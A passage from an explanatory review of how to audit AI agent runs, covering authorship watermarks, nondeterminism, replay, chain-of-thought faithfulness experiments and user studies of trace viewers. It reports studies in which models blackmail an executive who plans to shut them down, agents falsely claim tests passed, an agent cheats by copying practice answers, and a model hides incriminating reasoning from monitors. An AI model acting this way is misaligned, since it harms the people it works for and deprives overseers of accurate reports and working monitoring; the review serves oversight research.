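Sometimes only the agents' final text is left, for instance because an employee pasted it into an email. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, tested a way to recover which of several agents wrote each part. (Yi Nian is the first author of both this paper and *Auditable Agents*, which cites the results as evidence.)

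The method must be set up before the run. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts the probabilities of the tokens it writes, leaving a statistical pattern in the text. An auditor who holds all the keys slides a window along the text, scores how well each agent's pattern fits, and looks for the points where the best-fitting agent changes. The marking did not significantly reduce the agents' accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

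The team first tested the method on conversations among four to six agents, arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. Across the nine combinations of group size and arrangement, it assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. The language models GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, given only the text, assigned fewer than a third correctly.

A separate experiment tested a harder task, identifying which agent was responsible for a run's failure from the transcript. When marked transcripts included the agents' names, automated fault-finders named the right agent in 33% to 54% of cases, depending on the procedure. When all the names were removed, the fault-finders were right in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases using identities recovered from the marks, compared with 0% to 4.2% without marks.

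*Auditable Agents* reports the token figures and the failure figures close together, but they come from different data and measure different things. The difference between over 80% and under 25% is therefore not the effect of removing the names. That effect is the drop from 33–54% to 21.5–24.5%, and much of the difficulty was already there with the names in place.

The method is useful when several agents contribute to one document and all of them cooperate. Heavy rewriting gradually removes the marks, and Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test the method against someone trying to remove or forge them. It also recovers only authorship. If the shop had lost its log, the marks might show which agent wrote "your refund is approved", but not which policy page that agent had read.

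### Why a second run can differ at temperature zero

When a record has gaps, the obvious thing to try is running the agent again. Whether this gives the same run depends first on how the model picks its tokens. For each position, it computes a score *z* for every token it knows, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is the temperature. The software normally draws a token at random according to these probabilities, so two runs can differ. As *T* approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest score, and at exactly zero the software usually just picks that token. The same context should then produce the same output every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

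Computers round to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that the order of the additions varies mainly because the server's load varies. Many people had attributed the variation to the parallel parts of a graphics chip finishing at unpredictable moments, but a chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same answer each time. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects how the chip divides up the additions. The scores for the refund agent's next token can therefore shift very slightly depending on how many other people are using the server.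 If two tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one is chosen, and the model writes everything after that from a different context.

The lab ran the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, according to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's developer forum. The lab then rewrote the low-level routines, or kernels, to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the resulting slowdown at about 61.5% for the lab's version and about 34% after the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, improved it.

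Later work has confirmed the problem and looked for faster remedies. In *LLM-42* (2026), Gond, Kamath and colleagues sent 350 requests to a small model one at a time, then again under normal load. The first few hundred tokens typically matched, and some outputs matched for all 512, but after the first difference most pairs had almost nothing in common. When one request in a batch of 11 needed repeatable output, the fixed-order kernels cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%. Their alternative generates text the fast way, rechecks it in a fixed order and goes back only where the two results differ. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to controlled sizes, and reports 15% to 324% more output than with fixed-order kernels.

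*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found differences even without batching, when each request had the server to itself. They arose because servers save time by reusing earlier calculations for text they have already processed. Only the server's operator can apply any of these remedies, so a business that rents access to a model has to rely on the operator to do it.

Repeated agent runs are especially likely to diverge because agents write so much. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated runs of coding agents on the same tasks. At temperature zero, one model's runs typically diverged at token 56 and another's at token 32. In one case, two runs shared their first 93 tokens and then solved the problem in different ways.

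A small chance of a difference at each step compounds over a run. If each of 50 steps repeats with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the whole run repeats about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). For a 95% chance of repeating all 50 steps, each step would need a probability of about 0.999. *Agentic Security* (2026) states that, in general, if no decision repeats with a probability above *κ*, a run with *L* decisions repeats with a probability of at most *κ*ᴸ.

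In real runs, some steps repeat more reliably than others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding hardly affects tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, and matters mainly for those between 0.2 and 0.8. So a run may contain 49 steps that almost always repeat and one that repeats only about half the time. That one step matters much more to a reviewer if it is the decision to pay than if it is the wording of a greeting.

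### What stored tool results can and cannot fix

In a controlled replay, the harness returns stored tool results to the agent, which removes one large source of variation. Any remaining difference between runs comes from the model or the software around it. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) applies this idea in an experiment with ten simulated tools that always return the same result for the same call, so all the variation it measures comes from the model.

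Stored results don't guarantee that the model will choose the same action. Once it makes a call that has no stored result, anything the harness returns from then on is a guess, because the original run never went that way. Stored results also preserve mistakes, so if the search tool returned an outdated page, the replay will return it again.

A manager with the full context of step 4 can instead give it to the model 100 times, with the payment tool disconnected, and count how often the model tries to pay. If it tries 97 times, the payment was probably not a fluke, and she should look for the cause in the instructions or the retrieved page. If it tries 3 times, she has found a rare failure that a single rerun would almost certainly have missed. Hydari and Iqbal likewise advise measuring how often a behavior occurs when an agent's runs are expected to vary. The count is only as reliable as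 the stored context, and she can run this test only while the provider still offers the same version of the model.

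## Experiments on models: whether the recorded reasoning shows why the system acted

Suppose the manager in the refund case has filled every gap in her record. The policy page set a $100 limit when the agent read it, and nobody approved the payment. The context at step 4 also contained a memory note exempting the customer from approval and the customer's claim that a colleague had already agreed to the refund. Both came before the payment, but she can't tell from the record whether either caused it.

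The note caused the payment if the agent would not have paid without it, or would have been less likely to. She can't tell this from the record, because the run without the note never happened. But she can repeat her 100 trials of step 4 with the note deleted from the context. If the model tries to pay 97 times with the note and 12 times without it, the note caused most of the attempts. If it still tries 96 times without the note, the note had little effect, even if it is the most suspicious line in the trace.

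*Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies this idea to search agents. It deletes one of the ten documents a search returned, keeps everything before that step, and lets the agent continue. The paper attributes any later change to the deleted document "and to nothing else". That is too strong for a single rerun, because an agent may act differently even with an identical context. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) is more careful, noting that a single pair of runs doesn't establish what an individual action caused. In one of its examples, a coding agent fixed a bug after reading a test file, and failed in a rerun where it opened the documentation instead.

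Reading the agent's reasoning text takes less effort than running hundreds of trials. If the agent wrote "this customer is exempt, so I can pay", the text appears to show why it paid. Many researchers read reasoning text this way. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model.

### Hint tests

Reasoning text is called faithful if it reflects what led the model to its output. Researchers can't observe that directly, so they introduce a possible cause themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

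Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two models from early 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a hint changed the answer in those tests, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. In 10,276 cases, one of the five hints that added text changed the answer to the one it suggested. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

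Young also scored the same cases with a second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
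| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The choice of judge can affect the score more than the choice of model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in Anthropic's test. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser criterion and possible changes to the model. Each question had only one run without a hint, so some answers may have changed by chance, in which case the model had no influence from the hint to acknowledge. The exact percentages therefore mean little outside a particular test, but every model failed to mention some hints under both methods.

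The final answers mentioned the hint even less often. In a rougher keyword count, it appeared in about 28.6% of them, compared with about 87.5% of the reasoning texts. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were zero and 93%. A reviewer who sees only the final answer may therefore miss an influence that is plain in the reasoning text.

Agents often receive information through tools, a setting quite different from exam questions with hints. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this setting in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, using cues about a user's preferences, such as a summary of the user's politics. One scenario concerns a county-board vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue appears in identical words in either the user's message or a tool result. When the answer followed the user's preference, the team checked whether the reasoning stated a decision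 to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the cue.

All 15 models stated this decision less often when the cue came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as browsing history. Telling the models to name the source of all relevant information did not reliably help. These results suggest that the refund agent's reasoning is more likely to leave out the memory note than something the customer typed. The comparison is loose, though, because the experimenters wrote the tool call and the models only continued from its result.

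Gema and colleagues also tested how much the reasoning text helps detect this kind of influence. They asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to pick out tailored answers, and scored it on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect detection gets 1. When given both the answer and the reasoning, it scored 0.71 to 0.73. The reasoning added at most 0.019 to that score when the cue was in the user's message, and nothing detectable when the cue came through a tool.

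*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard questions with no planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and argues for it differently each time.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse an incomplete account with an unfaithful one, since no short text can describe everything a network computed. When they let models compute more, the share of hints mentioned rose to as much as 90% in some settings. For some models, more than half of the texts that the hint test had flagged counted as faithful on other measures. These findings are a good reason not to call every omission a deception. They help the manager less, because if the reasoning discusses the broken lamp and leaves out the memory note, every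 sentence may be true and she may still fix the wrong thing.

### Resampling

Hint tests can only detect causes that the experimenter planted. Resampling looks for causes in the model's own text, by rerunning the model many times from a chosen point. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tried it on ten mathematics problems that a small reasoning model solves 25% to 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect attempt at each. For every sentence *S*ᵢ in an attempt, they followed these steps:

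1. Cut the text just before *S*ᵢ and let the model continue 100 times. Each continuation starts with a new sentence, *T*ᵢ.
2. Keep the continuations in which *T*ᵢ differs in meaning from *S*ᵢ.
3. Cut the text just after *S*ᵢ and let the model continue 100 times.
4. Compare the final answers from the two sets.

They define the sentence's importance as

importance(*S*ᵢ) = *D*ₖₗ[*p*(answer without *S*ᵢ) ‖ *p*(answer with *S*ᵢ)]

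*D*ₖₗ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. If the refund agent paid 90% of the time with a sentence and 40% of the time without it, the sentence's importance would be about 0.75 (using natural logarithms). If the rates were 90% and 88%, it would be about 0.002.

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than sentences that carried out a calculation. An older method ranks calculations highest because it stops the model after each sentence and requires an answer. Bogdan and colleagues point out that the answer can depend on a calculation that an earlier plan had already made inevitable. A reviewer looking for where a run went wrong should therefore check the plan before the arithmetic, although 20 attempts at mathematics problems are a narrow basis for advice about agents.

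*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used resampling to test a stated motive. In the scenario, an AI assistant reads company email and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him. The team took 20 reasoning texts from this scenario for each of four models and resampled every sentence 100 times. Some sentences stated a motive outright, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations."

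Removing a sentence once is often not enough, because the model may write the same thought again a few lines later. The team therefore resampled until the thought no longer reappeared, and counted the attempts. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after roughly one to four attempts. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, similar to the shift from 90% to 88% in the refund example and lower than that of sentences in which the model planned the blackmail.

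A reader of one of these texts would probably have concluded that the model acted to save itself. The experiment suggests that writing the motive down had little effect on the decision. It doesn't rule out that something like the motive operated inside the model independently of those sentences. Macar and colleagues present the result as a null finding.

They also studied the opposite case, collecting 40 reasoning texts in which a model had followed a hint without mentioning it. They then gave the opening sentences of each text to the same model without the hint. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they included more sentences, usually with no sudden jump. Models with a hint also wrote "Wait", a common sign of reconsidering, 30% less often. The hint had slightly biased many small choices, so a reviewer would have found no single false sentence to object to.

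How an experimenter changes the text also affects the result. Sentences an experimenter wrote to discourage blackmail had little effect. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced in that context had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. If the manager types "nobody has approved this" into the stored reasoning and the agent still pays, she has not shown that approval was irrelevant, because the model may have ignored a sentence that didn't fit the rest of the reasoning.

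The main obstacle is cost. The attempts in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so running 100 continuations for each sentence takes about 14,400 reruns per text. A company might pay for that after a serious incident, but not to review every refund.

### Resampling whole steps of a run

A reviewer of an agent usually cares more about its steps than its sentences. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes several methods that delete or replace a step, rerun the agent from there and measure how the result changes. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead has the model choose the step again from the same context. But every later step can then also change by chance, which can make a harmless step look important.

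*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows this with a simulated run of four steps. Steps 1 and 3 have no effect. Step 2 retrieves a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and step 4 copies that value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of steps 2 and 4. In the original run both were 1, so the outcome was 1.

Redrawing step 2 and everything after it gives an average outcome of 0.5. But redrawing the irrelevant step 1 also gives 0.5, because step 2 then gets redrawn as well. The two steps therefore look equally important when reruns are compared with the original outcome of 1. Bogdan and colleagues avoid this by comparing reruns with other reruns. Keeping step 1 and redrawing everything after it still gives an average of 0.5, so step 1 makes no difference. Keeping step 2 as well raises the average to 0.95, so step 2 makes a difference of 0.45.

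Mahale solves the problem another way, by reusing the original run's random numbers in the later steps, so the record must store them. Irrelevant steps then always score zero. But the decisive step also scores zero in about one run in ten, because its direct effect on the outcome and its effect through step 4 cancel out, so a score of zero doesn't prove that a step was irrelevant. Redrawing also fails when the model always makes the same choice. If the refund agent tries to pay in 100 of 100 trials, redrawing that choice changes nothing, and the manager has to change the context to learn anything.

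The reviewer also has to decide what counts as the cause. *Causal Agent Replay* looks for the last step at which the outcome could still change, while Mahale looks for the step whose choice made the largest difference. On 60 simulated runs, the two rules picked different steps 52 times. In the refund case, one might pick the payment call and the other the step that fetched the memory note. Both answers are defensible, but they suggest different repairs. Mahale's results come only from simulation, and live agents are harder to analyze. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's chosen first action and reran it. At the next step, the original and the rerun chose the same action in only 28% of pairs. A reviewer can compare how often such reruns end badly, but she can't match their later steps one by one.

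### Agents' summaries of their own work

Most people who use an agent never read its reasoning or log, only the message it writes at the end. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared these messages with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions, which contained 355,942 tool calls.

On average, a message referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. This figure mainly measures brevity. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical message made four claims, and the method matched each claim to at most one action, so four claims could cover at most 7% of the actions. The figure also gives an omitted file listing the same weight as an omitted deletion. In a second test, a model tried to reconstruct from the message alone how many actions of each type the agent had taken, and scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is perfect. Messages were only 1.6 percentage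 points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed the agent's code, so a short message is a weak sign that the code will be changed.

False claims are more worrying than missing ones. One agent reported "All tests pass", although its log showed that it had only read and searched the test files. Another reported creating a request to merge code, but no command in its log created one. The team can't say how common such claims are, because their automated check was unreliable. On 99 claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, the checking model found support in the log for 66, while a person found it for 36.

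They also tested whether messages drift towards the agent's original plan. They reduced the plan, the log and the message to sequences of action types and calculated

drift = (share of the message found in the plan) − (share of the message found in the log)

where "found" means that the actions appear in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read, write and run tests, but only reads and writes. Its message says that it changed the file and ran the tests. Both actions in the message are in the plan and one is in the log, so the drift is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

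Drift was zero in the median session but tended to be higher when agents departed further from their plans (a rank correlation of 0.55). Part of this correlation follows from the definition of drift. If the log contains the whole plan in order, it also contains anything the message shares with the plan, so drift can't be positive. The definition doesn't explain the positive scores after large departures, which fit the example of tests that an agent planned, skipped and then reported. These scores don't show that the agent meant to mislead anyone.

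### When reasoning text is informative

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the main reply to the hint tests in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It argues that people should regard reasoning text as a scratchpad rather than as the model's account of its reasons. A model can use the hint "the answer is A" without a scratchpad, so there is no particular reason for the hint to appear there. But if the hint takes several steps to work out, the model has to write them down.

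METR tested whether recorded reasoning shows why a model acted by giving three models mathematics problems they could not solve, plus clues to the answers. One clue gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR first measured whether a model could use each clue without writing anything. In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, it found only three in which the text plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. Another model, which was given the reasoning but not the clue, correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and 96.2% of those that had not.

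These results are much better than those of Gema and colleagues, probably because the tasks differ. A model can give an opinion that happens to suit the user without explaining it, but a correct answer to an impossible problem needs an explanation. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues. Even on hard clues, the models did not reliably say they were using one, so a reader could see the working without being told that it came from a clue.

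The dispute is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning text is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation, but recommend continuing to use it for monitoring. METR likewise warns against taking it at face value. In practice, its usefulness to a reviewer depends on whether the behaviour under review was hard enough to need written reasoning. Planning a long sabotage probably is, but paying a refund after misreading a policy probably isn't, so METR's result offers the manager little reassurance.

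Results from 2025 may not apply to newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes the model's technical documentation, which calls the decrease "substantial". The evidence comes largely from tests that told Astra to evade monitoring, and OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. OpenAI suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning, which fits METR's argument. Even so, it concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought, although it has good reason to want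 this kind of monitoring to work.

### What a reviewer may infer

The manager can use a trustworthy log of actions and approvals to determine that the agent broke the rule, even if she doesn't know why it paid. She needs to know why only to decide what to fix.

The reasoning text can give her leads. If it quotes the $100 limit, the limit evidently reached the model, and she can stop suspecting that the harness dropped the page. If it gives the memory note as the reason for paying, she has a hypothesis worth testing. If it doesn't mention the note, she should not rule the note out, because a model can easily act on such a note without writing about it. She should test a sensible-looking explanation just as she would test an alarming one.

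A reviewer should treat the agent's closing message as a list of claims to check. "Refund approved and paid" makes two claims, and the log may support only the second. The reviewer can't infer anything from what the message leaves out.

To tell whether the note or the customer's line led to the payment, she would have to run the step many times with each removed, and with both removed in case either is enough on its own. The results would show only how much each affects the model's likelihood of paying in that context. If the agent pays 30% of the time without either, she can't be certain that this payment depended on them.

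## User studies of comprehension: finding out what happened in a run

Most reviewers will read the record of a run rather than rerun the model hundreds of times. Several teams have tested how well people understand such records by showing them runs in various displays and asking what happened.

In the refund case, such a study might ask which tool the agent called just before it paid. This tests comprehension, which is whether the reader can reconstruct the run from its trace. Verification means judging the run, such as deciding whether the agent should have paid. An experimenter can mark comprehension answers against the trace alone, but marking a verdict also requires a standard, such as the refund policy.

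A reader can understand a run well but judge it badly, or the reverse. The manager could list every tool call in order and still pass the run because she had forgotten the $100 limit. She could also understand very little of the run and reach the right verdict by comparing the amount with the limit and looking for an approval. Comprehension still matters, because a reviewer who has the sequence wrong may blame the wrong step, but it doesn't guarantee a good verdict. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people verifying an agent's work from a list of its steps missed small errors with large effects.

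### Two quizzes with right and wrong answers

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested VibeTrace, a display for the coding agent OpenCode. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested a display of the same name for long-running agents. Each team compared its own display with an existing one for the same agent.

| | Yan and colleagues (VibeTrace) | Zhao and colleagues (AgentGUI) |
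|---|---|---|
| Readers | 20 people who had used coding agents | 8 people |
| Runs | 10 excerpts from real coding sessions | 4 research runs of 19 to 40 minutes |
| Existing display | OpenCode's own log | Hermes Dashboard |
| Questions | 1 multiple-choice question per run | 14 or 15 per run |
| Correct answers, new display | 95% | 93% |
| Correct answers, existing display | 76% | 80% |
| Time per question, new display | 44 seconds | 90 seconds |
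| Time per question, existing display | 100 seconds | 145 seconds |
| *p*-value for accuracy | below 0.01 | 0.031 |
| *p*-value for time | below 0.001 | 0.023 |

In the VibeTrace study, each reader answered five questions with VibeTrace and five with the log. Two versions of the questionnaire balanced which runs appeared in which display. Of the 100 answers given with each display, five were wrong with VibeTrace and 24 with the log. The standard deviation of readers' scores was 11.4 percentage points with VibeTrace and 17.9 with the log.

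The questions were about how the run had proceeded, where an error was, or what had caused it. The overall scores combine all three types, so they don't show whether VibeTrace helped equally with each. Questions about the cause of an error come closest to a reviewer's work, but multiple choice makes them easier, because a reader may recognise the right cause in a list without being able to think of it herself.

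Each reader in the AgentGUI study saw two runs, one in each display. In one run, an agent trained a program to classify medical images, and in the other it improved a prompt for answering medical questions. With only eight readers, Zhao and colleagues used a test suited to small samples, based on each reader's difference between the two displays. If the display had no effect, each of the eight differences could just as easily have had the opposite sign, which gives 2⁸ = 256 equally likely combinations of signs. The *p*-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. It was 6 of 256 (0.023) for time and 8 of 256 (0.031) for accuracy.

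These results are reasonable evidence that AgentGUI helped these readers with these runs. The size of the benefit is much less certain, especially for accuracy, because one reader scored 50% with the dashboard. Without that session, the dashboard's average accuracy would be about 84% instead of 80%.

The quiz also told readers where in each display to find the relevant information. Zhao and colleagues sensibly did this to keep unfamiliarity with a display from distorting the comparison, but it meant readers did not have to work out where to look, which is a large part of a reviewer's job.

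The team had trouble deciding which answers were correct, even for factual questions. After the study, they dropped one question because it had no correct answer and accepted two answers for each of two others. These three were among fewer than 60 questions, all written by people who knew the runs well.

### Atlas: how well researchers felt they understood a run

A quiz is harder to write for a run that lasts over an hour and produces dozens of documents, because many of a reader's questions have no single right answer. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such runs with 14 researchers. Each researcher submitted two of their own research questions, and an agent investigated each one unattended. On average, a run lasted 84 minutes and produced about 170 items, including papers, hypotheses and experiments.

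The researchers then spent 20 minutes reviewing one run in Atlas and 20 minutes reviewing the other in an ordinary workspace, with a chat window and a document viewer. Atlas adds a tree of the agent's decisions and six ways of arranging its outputs. The researchers had written prompts to trace the run from beginning to end, find a decision they would have made differently, and choose a next step.

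The participating researchers rated statements such as "I could tell why the agent made the choices it made" from 1 to 7, but nobody checked whether their understanding was correct. The median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the ordinary workspace. For making sense of the outputs, it was 6.0 with Atlas and 4.0 with the ordinary workspace. The median workload on a standard questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 20, was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 with the ordinary workspace.

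In the ordinary workspace, participants rated keeping track of their place in the run lowest of all, and these ratings improved substantially with Atlas. But three of the 14 preferred the ordinary workspace for staying oriented, because Atlas's extra structure gave them more places to get lost. Two of them attributed this to still learning the interface.

Chance differences between the runs may explain some of the drop in workload. The runs researchers reviewed averaged 190 items in the ordinary workspace and 151 in Atlas.

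The ratings also can't show whether the researchers were right about why the agent made its choices. The tree displays reasons that the agent wrote down, and the experiments on reasoning text suggest that such reasons may be incomplete. At some stages, the prompts required the agent to list two or three options it had deferred, with a reason for each, unless only one path was plausible. The agent may therefore have listed some of the alternatives in the tree only to meet this requirement, without having weighed them.

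All 14 researchers reported more confidence about their next steps when they used Atlas. They rated statements such as "I would be comfortable building my next step on what this run produced." More comfort is good only if the run is sound, and Suh and colleagues state that their study does not establish that Atlas makes verification more accurate.

Ratings can also mislead when the scores being compared measure different qualities. *Graph of Trace* (2026), which presents a graph display for scientific agents, compares a score of 4.43 for the graph's interpretability with 2.51 for the usability of raw logs and code. Comparing usability scores for both is fairer, and the difference is still large, since the graph's usability averages 4.29 over the same seven cases.

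### Which features of a display helped

These displays differ from a plain log in several ways at once, and none of the studies tested the features one at a time. Some results can still be matched to a specific feature.

| Feature | Example | Evidence for this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping steps | VibeTrace puts each subtask on its own card | None separate from the whole display |
| Marking failed steps | VibeTrace colours them red | None separate from the whole display |
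| Charting time | AgentGUI draws how long each activity took | Questions about time took 59 seconds less |
| Collecting output files | AgentGUI lists them in one tab | Questions about outputs took 74 seconds less |
| Branching views | Atlas draws the options the agent set aside | Higher ratings for understanding decisions |
| Links from outputs to steps | Atlas connects a finding to the decision behind it | Higher ratings for tracing findings |
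| Filters | VibeTrace can show only slow or costly steps | None separate from the whole display |

The evidence is strongest for AgentGUI's time chart. The chart showed durations, while the dashboard gave only the time of each message, so readers had to work out the durations themselves. The *p*-value for these questions was 0.008 (2/256), the lowest the test can give with eight readers, so all eight must have been faster with AgentGUI.

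Both workspaces in the Atlas study contained the agent's notes on the options it had set aside, so the higher ratings for understanding decisions could be due to better arrangement of the information but not to better information. Suh and colleagues found that people could tell what the run had produced about equally well in both workspaces, but had difficulty seeing how the outputs related to each other in the ordinary one. One researcher found a graph of the relationships most helpful, while a visualisation specialist preferred a table because it was easier to interpret.

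VibeTrace's 95% result is for the whole display. The red marks probably helped a good deal with the questions about where an error was, but they mark only steps that failed technically. In one session that Yan and colleagues describe, a user saw three red steps after an agent failed to produce a web page. One came from a harmless limit on web searches, and the other two occurred because the agent had no tool for writing files. The marks showed the user where to look, and he found the cause in the agent's closing summary. In the refund run, every step succeeded, including the payment, so no step would be marked red.

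Some filters work only if someone has already judged the run. *TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a viewer for runs of agents that repair software. Users can filter for links labelled "misinterpretation" between two steps, where the agent drew the wrong conclusion from a test result, but a person must first read both steps and assign the label. The paper mentions an earlier project that spent months labelling about 14,000 such pairs from 120 runs. The study asked five researchers for their opinions of the tool and did not test whether it helped them answer questions about a run. They generally found it more efficient than raw logs, but at least one gave the lowest possible score to the statement that the graph was interpretable without guessing.

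To isolate the effect of layout, *ReTrace* (2025) presents the same AI-written summaries of reasoning text either as nested boxes or along a timeline. It compares the two layouts with each other and with the raw text. The paper also notes that boxes of equal size can make a minor phase look as important as a major one, and that a timeline can shrink a short but important phase. An approval check that takes one step out of 50 would be easy to miss on such a timeline.

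### Questions that suit the tool

The developers of each tool also wrote the questions, so they could easily favour the tool without meaning to. In an extreme example, Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026, *Graphectory Viewer*) gave five people 25 runs at a time and ten minutes to complete five tasks, such as finding a run that repeated a command at least 20 times or one with an output longer than 20,000 characters. The participants got 2 of 25 answers right with a command-line viewer and 21 with the team's graph display.

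The graph merges repeated actions into a single node, so it is well suited to finding repetition. Every participant used the command-line viewer first, so they had already practised the same five tasks before using the graph. Jyu and colleagues acknowledge both the fixed order and the choice of tasks as limitations. A short program could find most of these runs without a human reader, so the jump from 8% to 84% is weak evidence of how well people understand an agent's work.

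The same concern applies less strongly to Zhao and colleagues' study. Their questions covered overall activity, time, output files, terminal commands and debugging, and AgentGUI has a view for each. The dashboard contained the same information, so the comparison was not rigged, but the difference might have been smaller for a question that required combining views, such as comparing an instruction at the start of the run with a file the agent wrote half an hour later.

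Neither set of quiz results shows how readers handled questions that the record could not answer. In the original refund trace, the right answer to "Did anybody approve this?" is that you can't tell from the record. A clear display might help a reader notice that no approval is recorded, but it might also make the record look complete and encourage her to guess.

### Noticing an error without a prompt

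In Yan and colleagues' interviews, people tended to use the trace to answer a specific question rather than to reconstruct the whole run. Quizzing study participants about a run is therefore fairly realistic, except that a real reviewer has to think of the questions herself. Participants who are asked where an error is also learn that there is one. A display that shows who approved an action doesn't help a manager who never thinks to ask about approvals, even if she could find the answer there in seconds.

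Readers' quiz accuracy can be much higher than the share of errors a reviewer would find. Suppose a reviewer notices that something is wrong in 20% of bad runs, and then locates the error as often as readers in the VibeTrace study answered correctly. She would find the error in 19% of bad runs with VibeTrace (0.20 × 0.95) and about 15% with the log (0.20 × 0.76). The 20% is invented, and a good display might raise it, but the quiz did not measure how often readers notice that something is wrong.

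People can also notice an error without locating it. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports five trials in which participants failed to identify an error in an agent's work. In three, which used the cooking game Overcooked, participants saw that the result was wrong and searched the history, but did not find the first mistake. The agent had kept working after that mistake, and the participants had expected it to correct itself.

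The AgentGUI study could have tested whether people notice a problem without being prompted. In one run, the agent broke its instructions by copying the answers to the practice questions into its final prompt. The prompt scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test. Four people read this run, two in each display, but Zhao and colleagues don't report whether any of them noticed the cheating on their own. An open question at the start, such as "Did anything go wrong?", would have measured this.

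*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports three live experiments in which a person worked alongside a team of AI agents. Without prompting, the person noticed 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that the subordinate agents introduced. The agents often caught errors themselves, so the person would not necessarily have missed all the rest. The figures cover errors noticed during a run, when the person could see the experiment unfold, rather than in a review afterwards. The person often caught problems that required scientific judgement, particularly by looking at plots of the results.

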